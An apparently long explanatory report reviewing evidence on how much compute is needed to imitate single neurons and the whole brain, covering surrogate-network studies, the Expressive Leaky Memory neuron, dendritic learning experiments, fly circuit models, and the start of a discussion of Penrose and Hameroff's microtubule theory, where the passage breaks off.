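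To study the effect of shape, the researchers took 58 measurements of each neuron's dendrites. Total surface area was the best single predictor of the index and explained 74 per cent of its variance. Part of the reason may be that neurons with more dendrite also had more synapses in these models, so the network had more inputs to process. The best combination of four measurements explained 88 per cent, which is probably an overestimate because the researchers chose the four from 58 after seeing the results for only 24 neurons. They also report that 23 measurements explain the index completely, but a formula with 23 measurements and a constant can fit almost any 24 numbers exactly.

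The models' dendrites have no sodium or calcium channels, so they cannot produce the calcium spikes that Gidon and colleagues found in human tissue, which are one of the most distinctive features of human neurons. Aizenbud and colleagues explain that accurate, experimentally tested models of dendrites with these channels are still rare. Adding the channels could widen or narrow the difference between the species.

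### What the index measures

The index measures how hard a neuron is for one particular network to imitate after a certain amount of training, not how many operations the neuron performs. Doubling the index doesn't mean doubling the computation, and a score of zero would mean only that the network had reached an AUC of 0.999. A neuron could also be hard to predict for reasons that don't help the brain, for example if tiny differences in its input changed when it fired.

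Aizenbud and colleagues state that the values depend on the chosen network. A more powerful network would shrink the differences between neurons, and a weaker one would make simple neurons look complex. When they repeated the test on some of the neurons using networks with two and seven layers, the ranking stayed nearly the same. The 2025 review *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* also compares one human and one rat neuron from layer 2/3, and finds that the human one was harder to imitate at every network depth. The finding that human neurons are harder to imitate than rat neurons therefore seems reliable for these models, although the size of the difference depends on the network used.

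Smaller differences are less certain. The researchers trained three networks on each neuron, from different random starting points, and used the best one. For one rat neuron in layer 5, the three scores in the Hugging Face release range from 0.251 to 0.315. That spread is larger than the average difference between rat neurons in layer 5 and layer 2/3, which is about 0.036. The preprint reports that difference as barely statistically significant.

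### What the press made of the studies

Steigman (2026) wrote in the Hebrew University's press release, *The Secret of Human Intelligence*, that human neurons can perform more complex computations than "those of other mammals". Xinhua repeated the claim in *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026). Dolan (2026) also repeated it in *The secret to human cognition might lie in the complex computing power*, but explained that the work relied entirely on simulations. The only other mammal in the study was the rat. Aizenbud and colleagues list other primates as a subject for future research, so nobody knows whether a chimpanzee's neurons would score lower than a person's.

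To test how hard the neurons were to imitate, the researchers deliberately used a modest network, of a type that dates from 2018, because a more powerful one would have hidden the differences between the neurons. The release also calls this network "state-of-the-art", which is wrong.

Steigman says that a human neuron can, for example, tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. The simulated neurons received random spikes and never had to classify anything. In their 2020 preprint, Beniaguev and colleagues suggested teaching a simulated neuron to recognise handwritten digits as a future project.

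The claim that a human neuron has abilities "equivalent to those of a deep neural network" goes too far in a less obvious way. The experiments showed that a deep network can imitate a neuron, not that a neuron can do whatever a deep network of the same size can do. Training can change the weights in every layer of an ordinary network, so the same design can learn many different tasks. In Beniaguev and colleagues' account, a neuron learns only by changing its synapses, which correspond to the surrogate's input layer. The later layers stand for the fixed physics of the cell, so the neuron can perform only a small part of what the whole network could learn.

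*Single neurons might behave as networks* (Aronsky, 2021), the university's release on the 2021 paper, said that the work made it possible to compare the "processing power" of different neurons, and treated the number of layers as the measure. Idan Segev, one of the researchers, said in the release that he hoped networks built from such units would learn to recognise a cat from fewer examples, but stressed that the group still had to prove this. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) presented the result as a reason why AI was behind. But the experiment measured neither a brain nor an AI system. Comparing the two would require converting the surrogate's computation for one neuron into FLOP/s and multiplying by the number of neurons in the brain, which Beniaguev and colleagues' preprint does not do.

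## Can a neuron's behaviour be reproduced far more cheaply?

The behaviour of the simulated rat neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues imitated with a seven-layer network can be reproduced with far less compute. Carlsmith converted that network into about 2e10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2e21 for the whole brain. In 2023 another group matched its accuracy with about a thousandth of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This lowers the figure for the brain to roughly 1e18 FLOP/s, still above Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17. Tests with more lifelike input suggest that much simpler models may be nearly as good. But most of these smaller models copy simulations, so they can't show whether the simulations leave out something important.

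### The Expressive Leaky Memory neuron

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that the convolutional network was so large because its design was a poor match for a neuron. A convolutional network has no memory, so it has to process recent inputs again at every step. With 128 units, 1,278 inputs and a 35-millisecond window, this one has 5.7 million weights in its first layer alone. In a real neuron, past inputs leave changes in voltages and chemical concentrations that fade at different speeds, so the neuron doesn't have to process those inputs again.

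The Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron stores such fading quantities directly. Every millisecond, it goes through four steps:

1. sₜ = κₛ sₜ₋₁ + w xₜ. The input xₜ is 1 for an excitatory spike, −1 for an inhibitory one and 0 for no spike. Each synapse has a weight w and a trace s, which jumps when a spike arrives and then fades within a few milliseconds.
2. Δmₜ = tanh(MLP(sₜ, κₘ mₜ₋₁)). The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network with one hidden layer. It takes in the synaptic traces and what remains of the neuron's memory, and proposes a change to the memory. The tanh function keeps each proposed change between −1 and 1.
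3. mₜ = κₘ mₜ₋₁ + λ(1 − κₘ) Δmₜ. Each memory unit m loses a little of its old value and takes in some of the proposed change. The constant λ sets how strongly new input counts.
4. yₜ = v mₜ. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the predicted voltage and the probability of a spike.

The factor κ is exp(−Δt/τ), where Δt is the step length and τ is the time a value takes to fall to 37 per cent of its starting value. With steps of 1 millisecond and a τ of 25 milliseconds, a memory unit keeps about 96 per cent of its value at each step. The small network receives the old memory along with the new input, so the same spike can have different effects depending on what happened before, as in a real neuron.

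Spieler and colleagues trained the ELM neuron on the data that Beniaguev and colleagues had released, and used the same threshold for a good fit, an AUC of 0.991. The convolutional network had needed about 10 million parameters to reach it. An LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard design that also carries a memory from step to step, needed 266,000. The ELM neuron needed about 53,000, with 20 memory units and 40 hidden units.

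Nearly all of those 53,000 parameters connect the 1,278 inputs to the 40 hidden units. A second version, the Branch-ELM, removes most of these connections by adding up the weighted inputs of neighbouring synapses into 45 branch sums and passing only those sums to the small network. This version reached the standard with 8,104 parameters. The smallest fit that Spieler and colleagues report has 15 memory units and 5,329 parameters, and scored 0.9915. Its typical error in predicting the voltage was 0.66 millivolts, slightly lower than the convolutional network's 0.71.

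### What the model could not do without

Spieler and colleagues removed or shrank parts of the ELM neuron to find out which ones mattered. The model needed between 10 and 20 memory units to predict accurately, far more than the one or two changing quantities in most simple neuron models. The memories' timescale, τ, also had to be able to reach at least 25 milliseconds. The timescales didn't have to differ much, since a model in which every memory faded over about 25 milliseconds did well enough.

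Removing the hidden layer also made the model's predictions much worse, since it could then only add up its inputs and memories before the tanh step. However, the Branch-ELM did slightly worse when the researchers applied an extra nonlinear function to each branch sum. For this neuron, then, simple addition described what happens within a branch well enough, provided that a nonlinear step combined the branches afterwards. The Branch-ELM also relied on information about which synapses were neighbours, and its predictions got worse when the researchers scrambled the order of the synapses.

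A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the kind of point neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues had imitated with one hidden unit, scored only 0.912 on the same data. It made about ten times as many ranking errors as the smallest Branch-ELM. Poor fitting may explain part of this, because the fitted neurons may never have reached their firing threshold. But an ELM neuron with one memory unit and no hidden layer also scored only 0.926, so a point neuron is a poor imitation of this cell. The point neuron had 1,280 parameters, so about 4,000 more were enough to match the smallest Branch-ELM.

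### From one neuron to the brain

A rough calculation turns these results into brain compute estimates. It assumes that the computer uses every parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, and that the brain has 1e11 neurons that each need as much compute as this one.

| Model | Parameters | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 10 million | 2e10 | 2e21 |
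| LSTM | 266,000 | 5e8 | 5e19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | 1e8 | 1e19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | 1.6e7 | 2e18 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 1.1e7 | 1e18 |

The first row matches Carlsmith's conversion. The others are new calculations and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. For example, they leave out updates to the synaptic traces. But Spieler and colleagues point out that a more efficient program might need fewer FLOPs. All the traces in their model fade at the same rate, so a program could keep one trace per branch and add a synapse's weight only when a spike arrives. Most of the remaining computation would then be in the small network, which needs about 3,400 multiplications and as many additions per millisecond, or 7e17 FLOP/s for the brain.

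The estimate of 2e21 was at least a thousand times too high as a measure of the compute needed to imitate this simulated neuron. More than 97 per cent of the reduction came from using models with a memory and the rest from adding up inputs by branch, neither of which made the neuron simpler. Even the efficient version uses seven times more compute than the top of Carlsmith's range, because it recalculates every neuron a thousand times a second.

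These figures are upper bounds too, and they depend on the standard of accuracy. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, fitted ELM neurons of many sizes to the voltage in the same dataset. The part of the error that a larger model could remove fell steadily as a power of the number of parameters, over a hundredfold range of sizes. Accuracy did not jump at any particular size, so a stricter standard would have given a higher estimate. Some error may remain at any size. The 2023 paper raises the possibility that the simulated neuron is partly chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in its state grow until they change when it fires.

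### Lifelike input

A neuron's branches may interact in complicated ways under some inputs but not in normal activity. Ujfalussy, Makara and colleagues (2018), in *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, tested this with a biophysical model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron from the mouse visual cortex. They gave it more than 600 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses, and adjusted the input until the voltage in the simulated dendrites resembled recordings from living mice. The excitatory synapses formed 13 groups. Synapses in the same group tended to be active together and sat close to each other on the dendrites, which favours dendritic spikes.

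The researchers then tried to predict the voltage at the cell body with much simpler models, made of up to 23 subunits in six layers. Each subunit smoothed its inputs over time, added them up and applied an S-shaped function. A model with just one S-shaped function for the whole dendritic tree was more than 90 per cent accurate. Extra layers improved the predictions, but so did sending each input through two parallel channels with different speeds and S-shaped functions. Two other types of neuron gave similar results.

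At 10 FLOPs per millisecond, one nonlinear function per neuron would take 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain, in addition to the compute for synapses. This is about a thousandth of the Branch-ELM's figure, but Ujfalussy and colleagues predicted the voltage below the firing threshold and did not try to predict each spike to the millisecond. A voltage prediction that is 90 per cent accurate could still get many spikes wrong. Whether this matters depends on how much the brain relies on the exact timing of spikes rather than on how often neurons fire, which neuroscientists still dispute.

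A strong nonlinear effect in a brain-slice experiment is weak evidence that a neuron needs a complicated model, and a weak effect doesn't guarantee that a simple model will work. Ujfalussy and colleagues also simulated neurons that differed in the strength of their NMDA receptors relative to their other excitatory receptors. When up to 40 neighbouring synapses became active in quick succession, as in a typical slice experiment, one neuron responded with more than the sum of its inputs and another with less. Under lifelike input, their voltages were almost the same apart from a constant offset. Conversely, two neurons that behaved identically in the slice test responded very differently to lifelike input, because only one had NMDA receptors that weakened with repeated use.

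### Reduced models since 2025

Newer work also replaces dendrites with something simpler, but rarely omits them without a substitute. *Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) describes a model of a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus that keeps only the cell body and uses a small trained network to supply the current that would have flowed in from the dendrites. This model closely matched the voltage of a fully detailed simulation. A model of the cell body alone fitted worse, even when training could adjust its shape. This agrees with the ELM result that a few hidden quantities, but not a single voltage, can replace a dendritic tree.

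In *NOBLE* (2025), Ghafourpour and colleagues trained one network to reproduce a family of detailed models of the same human cortical neuron. The network ran several orders of magnitude faster than the usual simulation software. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends the method from one neuron to an entire cell type. However, a speedup over simulation software doesn't measure how many FLOPs the network uses. The detailed models are also based on recordings of cells driven by an electrode, which is a much easier test for dendrites than thousands of active synapses.

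### The tree-structure argument

Another argument for low estimates relies on the structure of dendrites rather than on fitting a model to a neuron. Carlsmith credits it to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei suggested that many forms of dendritic computation amount to adding up some of a neuron's inputs and applying a nonlinear function to the sum. Dendrites form a tree whose branches merge on the way to the cell body, and each branch passes its result to only one place. The number of nonlinear functions therefore can't exceed the number of inputs.

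This limits the extra compute. In Carlsmith's ten-branch example, the total rose only from 1,010 FLOPs to 1,120. Dendrites would add the most compute if every input had its own function. If an addition takes 1 FLOP and a function takes 10, the total is then about 11 FLOPs per input instead of 1, an elevenfold increase. If the function takes only about 1 FLOP, as a ReLU does, the limit is about twofold. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith* (2019), Eliasmith, a neuroscientist who builds large brain models, also suggested a twofold increase.

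An ordinary artificial network has no such limit, because each unit can send its output to every unit in the next layer. Each later layer of the convolutional network has about 570,000 weights for 128 units, which is more connections than a dendritic tree has room for.

The argument is weakest in its starting point, because the elevenfold limit applies to a point neuron that processes all its inputs at every time step, whereas Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s counts only the spikes that arrive. If a program recalculates each neuron every millisecond, 11 FLOPs per input and 1,000 to 10,000 inputs per neuron come to between 1e18 and 1e19 FLOP/s for the brain, which is close to the Branch-ELM's figure. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt 2e21, but it doesn't bring the estimate below 1e17 unless programs can recalculate neurons less often. Paul Christiano, another adviser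 to Open Philanthropy, thought they could, by collecting inputs over several time steps and then calculating all the output spikes for that period at once.

Output spikes also travel back into the dendrites, so one branch can affect another. Carlsmith accepts that this complicates the argument but notes that the tree still limits how much the branches can communicate. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* challenges the assumption that each input has a single route to the output, and presents evidence that several kinds of processing happen in parallel in the same branches. Two routes per input would roughly double the limit, a small change compared with the thousandfold differences between estimates.

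The argument would have a more serious problem if the functions themselves took a lot of compute. It assumes that each one takes only a few FLOPs and that a program doesn't have to repeat it many times per step. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann doubted that anyone knows this. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Shaul Druckmann* (2019), he called small multi-layer models of dendrites "really just a guess" about what is required.

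### What the simulations may leave out

Druckmann also questioned whether the biophysical models capture everything a neuron does. He added that random input makes dendrites look simpler than they are, because many of their nonlinear effects are strongest when neighbouring synapses are active together. The second criticism applies to the data behind the ELM neuron, which came from random input. It applies less to Ujfalussy and colleagues, who grouped related inputs and still found that one nonlinear function accounted for most of the voltage.

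Tests on real cells avoid the problem of copying a simulation. Carlsmith cites a review by Naud and Gerstner in which simple models without dendrites predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons in slices. But in those studies, experimenters injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites. Naud and colleagues later injected current into the apical dendrite as well. Their model, which had only two compartments, matched 72 per cent of the spikes after allowing for the neuron's own variability, compared with up to 76 per cent for the best models of cells with current injected only at the cell body. Adding dendritic input therefore made the predictions only slightly worse, though one electrode on a dendrite is a poor approximation of thousands of synapses. The most important test would compare a simple model with a living neuron receiving all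 its usual inputs, but nobody has done this because neuroscientists can't yet control or record all of those inputs.

If the simulations leave something out, adding it wouldn't necessarily raise the estimate by much. A slow chemical process that affects the whole cell might need only another memory unit, while thousands of separate processes inside the branches could need far more compute. Carlsmith also notes that better predictions don't always take more FLOP/s, since researchers may not have found the right model yet. The ELM neuron, for example, predicted the voltage more accurately than a network a thousand times its size.

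## Does the extra complexity do useful work?

Some of the extra complexity probably does useful work, but the measured benefits are small. In the tests so far, adding realistic features to a single model neuron helped about as much as adding a few simple units. In one study, dendrites made almost no difference when the timing of the inputs carried information. A neuron that takes millions of operations per second to imitate could therefore be doing work that needs far fewer. This evidence comes mostly from simulations, and the tasks were much easier than those the human cortex performs.

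### Hard to simulate or useful?

A surrogate network's size indicates how much compute it takes to reproduce a neuron's output in detail, but the brain may not depend on all of that detail. Carlsmith's hurricane is hard to simulate but does no useful computation. It is also hard to work out exactly where a falling leaf will land, but for most purposes it's enough to know that it will land roughly below where it started. A crude rule can therefore sometimes replace a detailed simulation.

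These comparisons are unfair in one respect, because other cells respond to a neuron's output, whereas nothing depends on the leaf's exact path. Learning can also change a neuron's synapses to make the neuron act as an AND gate, an OR gate or something more complicated, and a leaf can't be adjusted in this way.

A transistor is a better comparison because it is a working part of a computer. Even a first approximation of its physics takes three equations with 22 parameters, yet in a digital chip it only has to switch on and off. But engineers design chips to tolerate small variations in their transistors, and evolution may not have made brains as tolerant of variations in their neurons. Beniaguev (2023) speculates in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* that evolution does favour modular parts, because each can then improve without disrupting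 the others, and that the spike is a common interface between neurons. That could explain why neurons exchange such simple signals, but it leaves open how much each neuron computes before it sends one.

It can also take many neurons to imitate one artificial unit. An artificial unit can output any of hundreds of values, while a neuron either fires or stays silent in a given millisecond. Signaling one of 256 values in that millisecond by the number of neurons that fire would take 255 neurons, but that wouldn't make one artificial unit as powerful as 255 neurons. The surrogate experiments tested only how many artificial units it takes to imitate a single neuron. A network that had to reproduce only what a large circuit does as a whole might need far fewer units per neuron.

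The surrogate results are only weak evidence that a cortical neuron's extra complexity is useful. Imitating the neuron took a network larger than a single unit, but most biological processes are hard to simulate whether or not the details matter. If a single unit had been enough, that would have been strong evidence that the neuron's own processing needs little compute.

### The evolutionary argument

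In *Cellular computation and cognition* (2023), the biologist Fitch argues that every neuron is a powerful computer and that there are good evolutionary reasons for this. Signals between neurons take time and energy, so a calculation inside one cell can be faster, more precise and more energy-efficient than the same calculation in a network. Fitch cites an estimate by Boahen that hardware modelled on dendrites could use 400 times less energy than conventional artificial networks. He also notes that human dendrites are more complex than those of other mammals, and that within the cortex, neurons tend to be larger and more complex in areas that handle later stages of processing.

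Some circuits seem to use their dendrites to compute. In the retina, inputs that arrive in sequence along a dendrite towards the cell body can have a larger effect than the same inputs in reverse, which lets a cell detect the direction of motion. Some auditory neurons detect sounds that arrive at the same time. They can do this with two dendrites that each saturate, so the cell fires when inputs are spread over both dendrites but not when the same number arrive on one.

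These examples are good evidence that dendrites can be useful, but the operations are simple, and a computer can do them with a handful of FLOPs. *All neurons can perform linearly non-separable computations* also shows that a model neuron with a single voltage and saturating synapses can do some tasks that are impossible for a unit that only adds. Those tasks therefore don't require elaborate dendrites or much compute.

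The resources needed to grow and maintain dendrites are weaker evidence that their complexity is useful than they first appear. A neuron with thousands of synapses needs a lot of membrane to hold them, even if it only adds up its inputs, so large human dendrites may simply allow more connections. The ion channels that produce dendritic spikes are harder to explain this way, but they might mainly help signals from distant synapses reach the cell body.

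Ions flow through a dendrite without anyone having to calculate their movements, so a cell may need few resources to produce a complicated response that takes a lot of computation to simulate. If a dendritic mechanism let one neuron do the work of three, natural selection might well preserve it, but the mechanism would raise a brain compute estimate by a factor of about three at most.

Dendrites may also have evolved because they make learning easier. In *Reinforcement learning in dendritic structures*, Schiess, Urbanczik and Senn (2011) ask what advantage one complex neuron has over a network of simple ones that could compute the same thing. They answer that the neuron's output spikes travel back into its branches and give them immediate feedback, while a network would need extra connections to carry that feedback.

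Two of Fitch's other arguments support less than he suggests. In one, he cites experiments in which researchers stimulated a single neuron in the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch, causing 14 output spikes on average, and the rat responded as if it had felt something. This is remarkable in an area with about 2 million neurons, and it shows that one neuron's output can matter. It doesn't show that the neuron did anything complicated to produce that output, since a point neuron with the same connections could have had the same effect.

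Fitch also treats the control of genes as computation. He notes that some 1,600 proteins called transcription factors, if each is either present or absent, allow vastly more combinations than the brain has synapses. But 1,600 yes-or-no values take only 200 bytes to store, less than the 1 to 10 kilobytes that he attributes to a neuron's synaptic weights. The number of combinations is also a poor guide to speed. Fitch counts about 100,000 groups of genes with their own controls, and says that the proteins regulating them can stay attached for hours or days. Even if a program updated every group once a second, using one FLOP per update, this would add only 1e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain, which is within Carlsmith's range.

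### Can one neuron recognise a handwritten digit?

Researchers can test directly whether a neuron's complexity is useful by giving the neuron a task. For the digit test that Beniaguev and colleagues suggested, they would train the surrogate network and then transfer the result to the detailed simulation. In his thesis, Beniaguev describes a first attempt with the simpler XOR task. He kept the surrogate's internal weights fixed and trained only the connections from 300 incoming axons to the simulated dendrites. The axons carried two on-off signals, which changed every 50 milliseconds, and a constant signal.

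The surrogate learned the task, but the detailed neuron did not perform it reliably with the same connections and often fired when it should have stayed silent. A second attempt also penalised high voltages at those times. This reduced the errors, but Beniaguev still calls it a failure. He suspects that training had found adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit small errors in a network.

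The neuron may still be able to compute XOR, but the failure shows that a surrogate can be accurate on most inputs and still be misleading about the ones that matter for a task. This surrogate, a seven-layer network, had already passed a fairly demanding test. On clustered and synchronised inputs unlike those in its training, its AUC fell only from 0.992 to 0.981, while a one-layer network's fell from 0.979 to 0.879.

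*Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?* (Jones and Kording, 2020) showed that a model of a dendritic tree can classify images. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model is a tree of simple units, each of which combines two inputs and passes the result to the next. An image with 1,024 pixels enters at the tips, and the answer comes out at the cell body. Because neurons often form several synapses with the same partner, Jones and Kording also tested a neuron with 32 of these trees, all receiving the same image.

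The model only had to distinguish two kinds of image, such as threes and fives, so guessing would be right half the time. From each collection, Jones and Kording chose the pair that a linear classifier, their stand-in for a point neuron, separated least well. They also trained ordinary networks with almost exactly as many parameters as the trees. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

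| Images | Linear classifier | One tree | Network of 3 units | 32 trees | Network of 65 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87.5 | 92.2 | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.0 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 67.5 | 79.0 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 52.5 | 56.1 | 55.9 | 57.8 | 56.5 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 51.9 | 58.1 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 77.9 |

The trees beat the linear classifier on all four collections, so repeated nonlinear steps along a dendrite can be useful. But a network of three ordinary units did better than a single tree on the digits and the clothing, and about as well on the other two, so on these tasks a dendritic tree was no more useful than about three simple units. The linear classifier may also have been unusually weak, because each trial used only about 1,000 images of digits, which is few for a method that has to fit a weight for each of 1,024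 pixels.

The model also had advantages that a real neuron lacks. Training could adjust the connections between branches as well as the synapses, using an algorithm that has no known equivalent in the brain. Inputs were fixed numbers instead of spikes. The 32 copies of each input are also far more than the average of about four synapses per connection that Jones and Kording cite.

### What several synapses per connection add

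Beniaguev, Shapira, Segev and London got a simpler model neuron to recognise digits in a 2022 paper, which Beniaguev's thesis reprints. Distant synapses affect the cell body more slowly than nearby ones, so when an axon connects to a neuron at several places, a single spike produces several responses of different lengths. Learning can strengthen some of these responses and weaken others. The researchers added these adjustable responses to a point neuron and left out NMDA receptors and dendritic spikes.

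The neuron received each image of a digit column by column over 40 milliseconds, through 100 axons with five synapses each. It had to fire at the end if the image showed a particular digit, such as a three. Only about one image in ten showed that digit, so a neuron that never fired would be correct about 90 per cent of the time. For almost every digit, an ordinary point neuron did no better than this. The neuron with several synapses per axon did consistently better, and for some digits it came close to a statistical model that had a separate weight for every axon at every millisecond.

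In another test, the neuron had to learn to fire at arbitrary moments in response to random input. A point neuron could learn about 0.15 precisely timed spikes per axon, and the new model could learn up to about 0.45. More synapses per axon didn't raise this limit, because all the responses were approximately mixtures of three basic shapes. A point neuron matched the new model on both tasks when it received three times as many axons, with the extra ones carrying delayed copies of the signals.

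This gives an unusually clear figure for the value of one feature of real neurons. Having several synapses at different distances gave a threefold benefit, which a program could reproduce by keeping about three running totals per axon instead of one. The test conditions were favorable in some ways, since the same axon could both excite and inhibit the neuron and a teacher supplied the correct firing times. The test also didn't cover NMDA receptors, which might add more.

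### Can a realistic neuron learn to use its dendrites?

In *A synaptic learning rule for exploiting nonlinear dendritic computation*, Bicknell and Häusser (2021) trained a biophysical model of a layer 2/3 pyramidal neuron from the mouse visual cortex. The model included NMDA receptors and had 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory synapses placed at random. It had to learn to fire for only two of four pairs of colour and shape, as in the earlier example of the red square and the blue circle. No point neuron can do this by adding up firing rates.

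After each output spike, their rule changes a synapse's weight w as follows:

Δw = −α E Σₖ K(Δtₖ, V)

Here α sets the speed of learning, and E is the neuron's recent error on the current pattern. E is negative if the neuron should fire, which strengthens the synapses that helped it fire, and positive if it should stay silent. K estimates how strongly a small change in the weight would have affected the voltage at the cell body. It depends only on the time Δtₖ from the arrival of each input k to the output spike and on the local voltage V in the dendrite, both of which might be available at a real synapse. These estimates captured about 90 per cent of the variation in the true effects.

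Bicknell and Häusser compared the full model with one whose receptors didn't respond to voltage ("passive dendrites") and one with every synapse at the cell body ("point neuron"). They then made the task harder by using 49 pairs of features with random labels. Guessing would again be right about half the time.

| Task and type of input | NMDA dendrites (% correct) | Passive dendrites | Point neuron |
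|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pairs, firing rates only | 81 | 78 | 53 |
| 49 pairs, firing rates only | 73 | 72 | 62 |
| 49 pairs, single timed spikes | 70 | 71 | 72 |
| 49 pairs, timed bursts | 90 | 91 | 89 |
| 49 pairs, timed bursts within 75 ms | 80 | 77 | 67 |

Dendrites clearly helped when only firing rates carried information, and the neuron learned to use them without anyone arranging its synapses in advance. But passive dendrites did almost as well as those with voltage-dependent NMDA receptors, the feature that had made the rat neuron so hard to imitate. So the compute needed to imitate a neuron is a poor guide to how well it can do this task. In other simulations, though, the NMDA model handled noise and unfavourable arrangements of synapses better.

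With timed bursts, the point neuron did nearly as well as the neuron with dendrites, by learning to make the voltage changes from the right pairs of features coincide. Dendrites helped again when the whole pattern had to fit into 75 milliseconds, which left less room for differences in timing. How useful dendrites are in a real brain may therefore depend on how its neurons encode information and how quickly they have to respond.

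The learning process was also partly artificial. A "supervisor" provided feedback on whether the neuron had responded correctly, raised its voltage when it should fire and controlled the direction of every weight change. Bicknell and Häusser leave open which brain circuit would do this.

### Simple neurons in models of the fruit fly

A different kind of test is to model a whole circuit using simple neurons. If the model predicts what the real circuit does, the missing detail wasn't necessary for those predictions. The fruit fly is the best subject so far, because researchers have mapped the connections of its entire brain.

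Shiu and colleagues (2024) used that map to simulate more than 125,000 neurons as leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and the likely type of chemical signal. When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to taste and are needed to start feeding. It also identified neurons involved in cleaning the antennae. But the model had no spontaneous activity and didn't learn, and the researchers mostly tested which neurons became active, not exactly when they fired.

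Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) modelled 64 types of neuron in the fly's visual system, again with one voltage per unit. They took the connections from the map and fitted the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses by training the network to detect motion in videos. The trained network's responses agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, and it correctly predicted which cells respond to particular directions of motion. Fitch lists motion detection in flies as an example of what dendrites can do, but this model reproduced it with simple units and no dendrites. The researchers made one exception for a very large cell called CT1, which they represented as many separate units because its distant parts act almost independently.

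Failed simulations are harder to interpret. If a simulation based on a wiring map makes wrong predictions, the cause may be a few wrong neuron settings rather than the absence of dendrites. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) showed that networks with identical connections can behave very differently if their neurons differ in simple properties, such as how easily they fire. Recordings from a small share of the neurons were often enough to correct the model.

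The fly results are only modest evidence about the human cortex. A brain with few neurons has more to gain from making each one do several jobs, so the success of simple units in fly models gives some support to low compute estimates. But flies have nothing quite like a human pyramidal neuron, and the models reproduced brief, largely inborn responses. Dendrites might matter more for learning, or for combining information from many parts of the cortex.

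### What would count as useful complexity?

An experiment on a living brain would first have to show that performance on a task depends on what happens inside dendrites. The 2013 recordings from the mouse visual cortex provided some of this evidence, since neurons became less selective when the researchers suppressed their dendritic spikes. But the researchers altered only single cells and didn't test whether the animal's vision got worse. A stronger experiment would suppress dendritic spikes in many neurons while keeping their average firing rates the same, and measure the animal's behaviour.

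As another step, Bicknell and Häusser propose training animals to recognise combinations of features, then imaging the dendrites of neurons that respond only to certain combinations. If the neurons use the strategy in the model, the right combination should produce strong signals in a few basal branches, while the wrong one should produce weaker signals in many. Finding this pattern would show that the dendrites help with the task, but not how much compute a machine would need to do the same task.

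To measure how much dendrites contribute, researchers would have to build a circuit of simple neurons and train it on the same task and inputs as a real circuit, allowing it to use timing and extra neurons. The compute it needed to match the real circuit would be an upper bound on the compute needed to replace the dendrites' contribution. Repeating the comparison with larger circuits would show whether the compute per replaced neuron grows or shrinks with circuit size.

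How much dendrites helped would matter more than whether they helped at all. If a pyramidal neuron did the work of three or even ten simple ones, its complexity would be useful, but an estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s would rise to at most 1e16. The top of Carlsmith's range, 1e17 FLOP/s, already allows about a million FLOP/s for each neuron, while an estimate of 1e21 FLOP/s requires 10 billion.

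## How high do the highest estimates go, and does physics allow them?

The highest well-known estimate for the brain is 1e27 operations per second, ten billion times the top of Carlsmith's range. It comes from counting proteins inside neurons rather than counting synapses. If each operation erased one bit, the brain would need at least 3 million watts, but it runs on about 20. Reversible or quantum computation could in principle avoid this limit, but nobody has shown that the brain uses either. Some proponents of this estimate also argue that human understanding can't be computed at all, a separate claim that gives no FLOP/s figure.

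### What Penrose and Hameroff propose

Microtubules are hollow tubes inside cells, about 25 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) across. They form part of the scaffolding that gives a cell its shape. Each tube usually consists of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. When a cell divides, microtubules pull its chromosomes apart. In neurons, other proteins also carry supplies along microtubules to distant synapses.

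Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist at the University of Arizona, became interested in microtubules as a medical student. In *Consciousness, Microtubules, & ‘Orch OR’* (2014), he recalls that by 1992 he had a biological structure that might explain consciousness but no mechanism. The mathematician Roger Penrose had a mechanism without a structure, and the two combined their ideas in a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. The theory includes three claims that could be true or false separately.

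One claim is that microtubules process information. In simulations from the 1980s, Hameroff and his colleagues treated each tubulin as a two-state switch controlled by electrical forces from its neighbours. Patterns of states travelled along the tube, collided and produced new patterns. This model needs no quantum physics, and an ordinary computer can run it.

Another is that microtubules work as quantum computers. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. Penrose proposes that a superposition collapses into one state by itself after a time

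τ = ħ / E

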